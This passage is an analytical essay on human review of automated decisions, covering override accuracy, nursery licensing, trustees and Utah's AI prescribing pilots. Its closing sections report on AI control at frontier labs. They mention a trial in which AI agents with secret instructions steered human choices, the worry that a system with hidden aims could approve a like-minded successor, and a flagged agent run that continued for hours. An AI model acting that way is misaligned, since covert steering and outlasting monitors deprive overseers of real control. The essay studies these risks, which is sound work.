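Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. Elish objects that people focus on the operator and overlook the designers and managers who had at least as much control. Her objection holds even if the operator did something wrong.

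Her older example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Their instruments appeared to show too much water, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Newspaper headlines blamed human error.

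Blaming a person for a flaw in a system can leave the flaw uncorrected. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues describe how a new navigation system let one steering station take control from another and displayed a notice so small that neither helmsman realised which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version of the system and installing it on its destroyers.

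Trustees have particular reason to worry about this because they can be personally liable to the beneficiaries, whereas a public official who signs a bad refusal usually leaves her agency to defend it. *Humans Outside the Loop* observes that contracts limiting liability help distance AI developers from the harm their products cause. Suppose a trustee loses £80,000 of the grandchildren's money by following a faulty system, and the supplier's contract limits its liability to the £600 annual fee. The grandchildren will sue the trustee, and she will recover very little from the supplier. The article proposes moving liability from the human in the loop to the people outside it who make the important choices about the product.

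The main reply is that a person is a crumple zone only if she lacked control. A safety driver has seconds to react, often after a long uneventful period. The nursery official, by contrast, could have read the file, and excusing her for not reading it would not make the designers more careful.

It therefore matters who decided how much time she had. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures of human review are outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how an organisation set up the review, without scapegoating the reviewer. If a manager allows four minutes per file, the manager should answer for refusals that nobody could have checked in that time. If the manager allows an afternoon and the official signs a refusal after four minutes, the official should answer for it. The supplier could be at fault in either case. The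 problem can be fixed without removing the human decision, but an inquiry has to examine more than the conduct of the official who signed the letter.

### Nine jobs for a reviewer

It is hard to judge whether a reviewer does more harm than good without knowing what she is there to do. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers seldom specify this. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, so they add a person to the process. The combination can have the weaknesses of both instead of the strengths lawmakers expect. For example, a hurried person may trust a rigid system.

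Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a human in the loop might have. In the nursery agency, they might look like this:

| Job | What the official would do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Catch a wrong date, an unusual case or a bias against some applicants |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the process, when the system breaks down |
| Justification | Give the applicant reasons |
| Dignity | Treat the applicant as a person and not just as data |
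| Accountability | Answer for the refusal |
| Standing in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks of AI |
| Friction | Slow the process down, so that a fault can't cause 500 refusals overnight |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might otherwise take |
| Interface | Help applicants deal with the system |

These jobs require different things. An official whose job is to add friction does it by taking her time, even if she never finds a mistake. One who has to correct errors needs the file and enough knowledge to assess it. One who has to answer for the refusal needs real control over it, or she becomes Elish's crumple zone. The jobs can also conflict. An agency that asks an official to treat every applicant as an individual may get less consistent decisions, and one that wants 15 refusals an hour can't also expect her to slow things down.

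An agency can give some of these jobs to different people. A helpline worker can guide applicants through the system, and an engineer can shut it down. Justifying a decision is harder to separate from making it, because whoever writes the reasons must be free to change the result.

Crootof and colleagues say they generally disagree with each other about whether people or algorithms should make particular decisions, so they take no joint position on that. They do argue that regulators should regulate the person and the machine together, as regulators of railways and nuclear reactors have had to do. For a nursery regulator, that would mean rules about workloads and screen design as well as a rule that a human must sign. An official who never improves the system's accuracy may still serve another purpose, but if an agency keeps her to correct the system's errors, it should check whether she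 does.

### When overrides lower accuracy

Imagine that a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 100 of them. In 40 cases she is right to do so, and in the other 60 she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The number of right decisions is now

900 + 40 − 60 = 880,

so her work has reduced accuracy from 90% to 88%.

She isn't a careless reviewer. She found 40 of the system's 100 mistakes and agreed with it in 840 of the 900 cases it got right. If she had picked 100 recommendations to override at random, only about ten of those overrides would have been right. But anyone who heard only about the 40 people she helped would think her review was essential, because they wouldn't know about the 60 correct recommendations she overrode.

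The general condition is simple. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *N* the number of cases, *m* the number of overrides and *q* the share of overrides that are right. Each right override adds one correct decision, and each wrong one removes one, so the total becomes

*aN* + *qm* − (1 − *q*)*m* = *aN* + (2*q* − 1)*m*.

This is more than *aN* only if *q* is greater than ½, so more than half of her overrides must be right, no matter how accurate the system is or how often she intervenes.

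The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find. At 90% accuracy there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example she overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 6.7% of the right ones, so she is only six times as likely. At 98% accuracy she would have to be more than 49 times as likely, so a reviewer who improves a less accurate system could make a more accurate one worse.

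The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If they aren't, the direction of the overrides matters. Say that licensing a nursery which goes on to have a serious breach does 19 times as much harm as refusing a good one, and count the harm of a needless refusal as 1. With 40 right overrides and 60 wrong ones, the results are:

| What the reviewer did | Harm avoided | Harm added | Overall |
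|---|---|---|---|
| Refused 100 applicants whom the system would have licensed | 40 × 19 = 760 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 700 less harm |
| Licensed 100 applicants whom the system would have refused | 40 × 1 = 40 | 60 × 19 = 1,140 | 1,100 more harm |

Overrides that change a licence to a refusal reduce harm if more than 5% of them are right. Overrides that change a refusal to a licence must be right more than 95% of the time to do so. Both thresholds, like the one for an "unacceptable risk", depend on how much worse a breach is than a wrongful refusal, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the reviewer is helping.

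One good reply to the accuracy objection is that an agency can change which recommendations she overrides. Suppose that in 30 of her 100 overrides she had learned something that wasn't in the system's data, for example by phoning the fire authority, and that 27 of those were right. In the other 70 she acted on a general impression, and 13 were right. If she had made only the 30 overrides based on new information, accuracy would have risen to 92.4%, higher than the system's alone. Crootof and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which software may calculate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the doctor knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

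The accuracy objection also depends on the system being accurate, and some are very inaccurate. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and started taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. When a person reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to have a person involved in every fraud finding.

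The two Michigan figures may come from different kinds of cases, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. The figures are still strong evidence against letting that system act alone. They also support Green's argument, because a process that wrongly accuses 44 people out of every 100 isn't safe either, and the agency should have found this out before using it.

### What a better diagnosis can show

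Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better alone and raise it when the person was. In one of their examples, detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69% (KMWorld, *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues*).

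Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how people combine advice with their own judgement than of what AI can do now. Later medical trials don't show that the problem has gone away. In the trial of 50 doctors with written cases, the language model alone outscored the doctors who used it. The Spanish family doctors did better with an assistant than without one, but that doesn't show whether they did better than the assistant would have done alone.

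The gap between AI and people working without it has also widened. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses, like a panel of doctors. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

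Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, rightly criticised the 2025 version of this research because its 21 doctors, who scored 20%, couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. Allowing reference materials answers part of that criticism, and a large gap between the AI and the doctors remains. But IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle such difficult cases, and that the study didn't include specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't show what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that other researchers, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, have already gone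 beyond simulations in a study also published in *Science*.

Microsoft's study compares AI alone with doctors alone, so it doesn't measure what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer. The rule that more than half of overrides must be right doesn't carry over directly, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, leaving accuracy unchanged. Her overrides improve accuracy if she corrects more wrong diagnoses than she replaces right ones with wrong ones. A doctor who is right in 36% of such cases would need a good reason to overrule a system that is right in 83%.

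This is relevant to regulators and trustees too. Part of a licensing decision, for example, resembles diagnosis, because the official has to work out from incomplete evidence what is happening at the nursery. If an AI system becomes much better than officials at this, an official who rejects its factual findings on instinct will probably do harm.

But the researchers already know each simulated patient's diagnosis, whereas there is no known correct answer to whether someone is "fit to care for children" or how to divide a trust fund between two grandchildren. The simulated patients also have no reason to deceive the doctor, but a nursery owner may hide a staff shortage from an inspector. A trustee must also watch for an adviser's conflicts of interest, which a diagnostic test doesn't involve. And a diagnosis still leaves a decision to make. A patient who learns that she has cancer has to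 choose between a treatment that may give her an extra year and one that will leave her well enough to travel.

So the study supports giving AI more influence over factual questions. It offers much less support for letting AI choose between different people's interests, because it doesn't test that.

### Answering for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that having a human in each decision is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. Others in finance, speaking at a Bloomberg event in October, stressed the importance of the human in the loop, though Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*,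 asked how long that would last.

The regulators' position makes sense for much of what banks do. A bank's software may have to approve or block a card payment in under a second, too quickly for an employee to review it. A senior employee can still decide how many legitimate payments the bank will block to stop one fraud, and review the results each week.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime already makes this kind of accountability personal. A bank must name the executives responsible for particular parts of its business. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can take action against the responsible executive unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it. For an AI system, such steps might include testing it before use and stopping it if its errors increase.

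Blaming the executive also makes more sense than blaming a rushed reviewer, because she has the control that Elish's operators lacked. She can pay for tests, hire more staff or withdraw the system. She could still become a crumple zone if the supplier refused to tell her how its system performed, but unlike a caseworker, she could refuse to buy from that supplier.

Overall accountability works less well when failures are hard to see. A bank that blocks too many payments soon hears from its customers, and fraud losses appear in its accounts. A nursery that never opened because its application was wrongly refused leaves no such record, so the agency head could oversee years of wrong refusals and sincerely report that the system was working well. Holding her to account properly would require audits of refused applications as well as complaints and breach figures.

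Accountability for the system also does little for a trustee, who may make only a dozen important decisions in the life of a trust. She has so few results to monitor that being accountable for the system is much the same as being accountable for each payment. And where the trust deed gives her a discretion to exercise herself, the system's good average performance is no defence if she never considered the grandchildren's needs.

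A public agency can have both accountability for the whole system and attention to individual cases. If it refuses 10,000 applicants and 97% of the refusals are right, its head may have good reason to keep the system. The 300 applicants who were wrongly refused still need someone with the time and authority to reopen their files, and the agency doesn't know in advance which applicants they are.

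## Can people set the rules and leave the individual cases to AI?

An agency head who answers for 10,000 licensing decisions can't make each of them herself, but she could make the most important choices in advance: what the AI system should aim for, what it may never do and how much risk is acceptable. The system would then apply her rules to each applicant. If this works, people keep control of the decisions without reviewing every file.

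### Rules that settle the case

Suppose 2,000 nurseries apply to renew their licences each year, and the law lets the agency automate renewals. The software renews a licence if the nursery has a valid fire certificate, enough staff for its number of children and no complaints since its last inspection. It sends every other application to an official.

These renewals suit delegation well. Two people checking the same nursery would nearly always agree on whether it meets the conditions, and with 2,000 similar cases a year, it is worth spending weeks to get the rule right. If the software renews a licence by mistake, an inspector can find the error later and the agency can withdraw the licence, though that comes too late for a child who has already been hurt. The software also can't refuse a renewal, so no nursery loses its licence unless a person has looked at its file.

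A clear rule isn't enough if the software can't identify who meets it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes an aid programme in Togo that aimed to reach the poorest 29% of households. The country had no comprehensive register of household circumstances, so a model ranked households by their mobile phone data. In rural areas, it missed 53% of the households that should have qualified. The model may still have been the best option, since the government's alternatives, which selected people by where they lived, would have missed 55% to 67%. But even though people had set the rule, the households the model missed went without aid because its predictions were wrong.

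Nowak proposes that people set the weight of each of seven criteria for allocating aid. Software would then rank households in a queue for a person to review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". This limit protects people less when money is short. If there is enough for 3,000 households and the software ranks a family 5,000th, the family gets nothing unless a reviewer reads that far down the queue. Nowak has so far trained the model only on choices made by simulated people.

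### When applying a rule takes judgement

Utah has been testing how much medical work AI can do under rules that people set. The state signs temporary agreements that relax state rules for a particular company. One covers Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these renewals as "routine, guideline-based".

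The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed, arguing in an April letter that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

They were partly disagreeing about what the rule is. Software can easily apply "renew if the patient has taken this drug for a year and reports no side effects". The board meant something more like "renew if the drug is still right for this patient", which takes judgement. The simpler rule usually gives the same answer. But a patient on blood pressure tablets may report no side effects because she thinks her dizziness is just old age. A doctor who heard that she had fallen twice might connect the dizziness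 to the tablets.

The agency could add a question about falls, then another about the next problem somebody notices. It could also give the system more information. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and treated the limited list of drugs and the state's oversight as reducing the risk. But a record helps only if the system identifies the relevant information in it.

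The usual solution is to send difficult cases to a person. Legion Health's similar pilot for psychiatric drugs requires this for higher-risk cases and those outside its scope, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. This works well for exceptions that people foresaw. For the rest, the system must detect that the rule doesn't fit, which can take as much judgement as deciding the case. A language model may do this better than a fixed checklist, but the case then depends on the model's judgement and hasn't been settled in advance by the people who wrote the rule.

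### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI starts new treatments as well as renewing old ones. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their faces and answer questions about their health. The system then chooses from a short list of topical treatments that people have approved. Patients who need tablets or don't improve go to the company's clinicians, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports.

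*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. These can be compared with the definition of *meaningful review* of clinical AI in a law that Utah officials drafted in November. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that under this definition, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it.

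| Patients | What the physician does | Meaningful review under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Yes, if she has enough time and information |
| About the next 500 | Checks prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | No |
| Everyone after that | Checks a sample each week, after the system has issued them | No |

By this standard, the AI starts deciding with the 101st patient. The draft says that checking only a sample of outputs, or checking an output after it has reached the patient, isn't meaningful review. It also rules out letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it.

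The AI could in effect be deciding even earlier. The draft doesn't count review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. A physician who approves each prescription after a few seconds is only rubber-stamping it. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That is a good sign about the recommendations, but physicians who were rubber-stamping them would also agree with nearly all of them.

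People wrote the list of treatments the AI may prescribe, and that list limits how much harm a wrong choice can do. But after the first 100 patients, the AI still decides whether the spots in a patient's photograph are acne and which treatment she gets.

Moving from daily checks to weekly samples therefore doesn't change who decides, but it can let mistakes last longer. A physician who finds an unsuitable cream the next day can tell the patient to stop using it, which will usually be soon enough. If she checks only one prescription in ten, she will never see most of the mistakes. She can still use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, which is useful for deciding whether to continue the pilot.

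The first stage is too small to reveal rare mistakes. If the system makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 500, there is about an 82% chance that it makes no such choice for the first 100 (0.998¹⁰⁰). Over the first 600 patients, that chance falls to 30%. The company's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could provide much better evidence if independent doctors checked the answers.

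A pilot can move through its stages slowly. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, worries about the later stages of such pilots, because human review then becomes occasional instead of continuous.

### Giving the AI part of the authority

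Utah's stages switch from a physician's approval to the system's in one step. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a more gradual method, in which an organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently tested process:

executed recommendation = *a* × AI recommendation + (1 − *a*) × reference recommendation.

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the organisation ignores the AI, and at 1 it does whatever the AI recommends.

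Suppose a trustee's advisory firm has an established method that recommends putting 40% of the fund in shares, while its new AI system recommends 70%. The firm has used the system for only a few months, so it sets *a* at 0.3. The result is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%.

If the system does well for two years, the firm might raise *a* to 0.6, which gives 58%. If markets then start behaving in ways the system has never encountered, the firm could cut *a* to 0.1, which gives 43%.

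The formula makes the AI's influence on the result explicit. If *a* is 0.3 and the AI's recommendation rises by 10 percentage points, the result rises by three points. Psychologists measure the same quantity as *a* and call it the weight of advice, but here the organisation chooses it beforehand.

Dixon's method updates *a* as evidence arrives. It relies mainly on the AI's record and the risk of being wrong, and gives little weight to the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, Dixon's method did better than five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a policy that moved straight back towards the reference did better. The simulations scored each policy on the objective Dixon's method was designed to optimise, so they don't show that an organisation should want that objective.

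The formula suits portfolios because a fund can hold 49% in shares, but a nursery either gets a licence or doesn't. Suppose the AI recommends refusing the licence (0), the official would grant it (1), and *a* is 0.3. The formula gives 0.7. If the agency rounds to the nearest whole number, the official's view prevails in every disagreement when *a* is below 0.5 and the AI's prevails in every one when it is above, so authority is no longer shared. The agency could instead grant the licence with a probability of 70%, but it would have trouble explaining that to an applicant who lost the draw.

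A better option is to combine the estimates behind the recommendations. Suppose the AI estimates the risk of a serious breach at 12%, the official estimates it at 3%, and the agency refuses a licence to anyone above 5%. If the AI's estimate gets a weight *a* of 0.3, the combined risk is 5.7% and the applicant is refused, but if *a* is 0.2, the risk is 4.8% and she is approved. Whoever chose *a* has therefore decided her case, probably without knowing anything about her.

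Averaging can also produce a decision that neither side would recommend. Suppose the AI recommends spending £45,000 of the trust's money on an operation for the younger grandchild, and the trustee's other adviser recommends spending nothing and waiting. With *a* at 0.3, the trust pays £13,500, which is too little for the operation.

Reasons can't be averaged like numbers either. The AI might recommend 70% in shares because the younger child won't need most of the money for years, and the established method might recommend 40% because her medical bills could arrive at any time. Neither reason supports the weighted average of 49%. The trustee could say she gave the AI a weight of 0.3 because it was new, but that explains her procedure, not why 49% is right for the grandchildren. If she has a duty to give reasons, she should treat 49% as a proposal and check whether she can defend it.

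### Keeping some decisions for people

Another approach is to list the decisions that AI may not make, as the proposal for a "Non-Delegable Core" of government does. Legion's agreement with Utah allows its system to renew certain psychiatric drugs, but not to diagnose, start treatment, change doses or switch drugs. Less than seven months after Utah signed that agreement, Nolla's system was starting acne treatment. The two agreements are consistent, since a wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong psychiatric drug, but they show that a decision reserved for people in one agreement can be delegated in the next.

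AI companies face the same choice about their own research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that AI agents now write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By the company's measure, AI led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating those too. They are particularly worried that a system with hidden aims could approve a successor that shares those aims.

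They want companies to tell governments, directly or in published safety reports,

- which major decisions they reserve for people,
- how they make sure that those people form their own judgement, and
- about any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Decisions reserved for people might include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

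A list by itself guarantees only that a person will sign off. Pistillo and colleagues warn that "Formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision", because people tend to approve what those working for them propose. They cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They give no figure for people without the agent, so we can't tell how many it swayed.

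A company's reviewers also depend on AI for much of what they know. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50 of them. AI agents help test new models and analyse the results. So a committee deciding whether to release a model may be in much the same position as the nursery official with her two-page summary, even though the decision is on its reserved list.

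Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing these people with planted errors and reporting how many flawed proposals they reject. The nursery agency could test its officials the same way. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The method suits screeners, who see thousands of bags, better than a committee that approves a few large training runs a year. If the committee rejected four of five planted proposals, its true rejection rate for flawed proposals could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The test could still be worth running, because approving even one proposal with a serious and obvious flaw would be a bad sign.

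### Taking the decision back

People who delegate cases to AI need to find out when the delegation is going badly. Nolla sends the state monthly reports. The director of Utah's AI office told KSL that these include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. But a patient who was simply prescribed the wrong cream may never report a problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also provides for outside auditors, who could ask dermatologists to prescribe for the same photographs without seeing the system's choice.

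Auditors need access to the evidence. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far of an AI company's automated research. An audit of reserved decisions would be worth little if the company could withhold the proposals its committee approved.

An appeal has to let a person question the rule as well as its application. If the nursery agency refuses an applicant because her combined risk was 5.7%, someone must be able to ask whether the AI should have been given a weight of 0.3 in a case like hers. People endangered by a reckless decision inside an AI company may not know about it, so appeals protect them less and disclosure to governments matters more.

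Utah's agreement with Nolla ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it. This is a sensible default because anyone who wants to continue the delegation has to justify it. The agreement also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its system's outputs, so it can't leave patients with the cost of its mistakes.

Even when people have the formal power to stop a system, using it may be slow or set a company's work back. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Competition also discourages companies from taking work back from AI. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, so each human approval the company removes could speed up its research.

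Withdrawing a delegation also requires people who can do the work themselves. In Dixon's formula, a firm returns to its reference process by setting *a* to 0, but this removes the AI's influence only if that process is still independent of the AI. Suppose the analysts who produce the reference start consulting the same AI system, which recommends 70% in shares, and move halfway towards that recommendation, from 40% to 55%. With *a* still at 0.3, the fund now puts 59.5% in shares instead of 49%. The AI's real weight has risen from 0.3 to 0.65, although nobody decided to give it more authority. If the firm then sets *a* to 0, it still puts 55% in shares rather than the analysts' original 40%.

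The nursery agency could avoid this by choosing 100 of its 2,000 renewals at random each year and having officials decide them without the software. At two hours each, these renewals would take 200 hours. The officials would stay in practice, and the agency could compare their decisions with what the software would have done. The officials might also find a nursery that meets every condition in the rule but shouldn't have its licence renewed.
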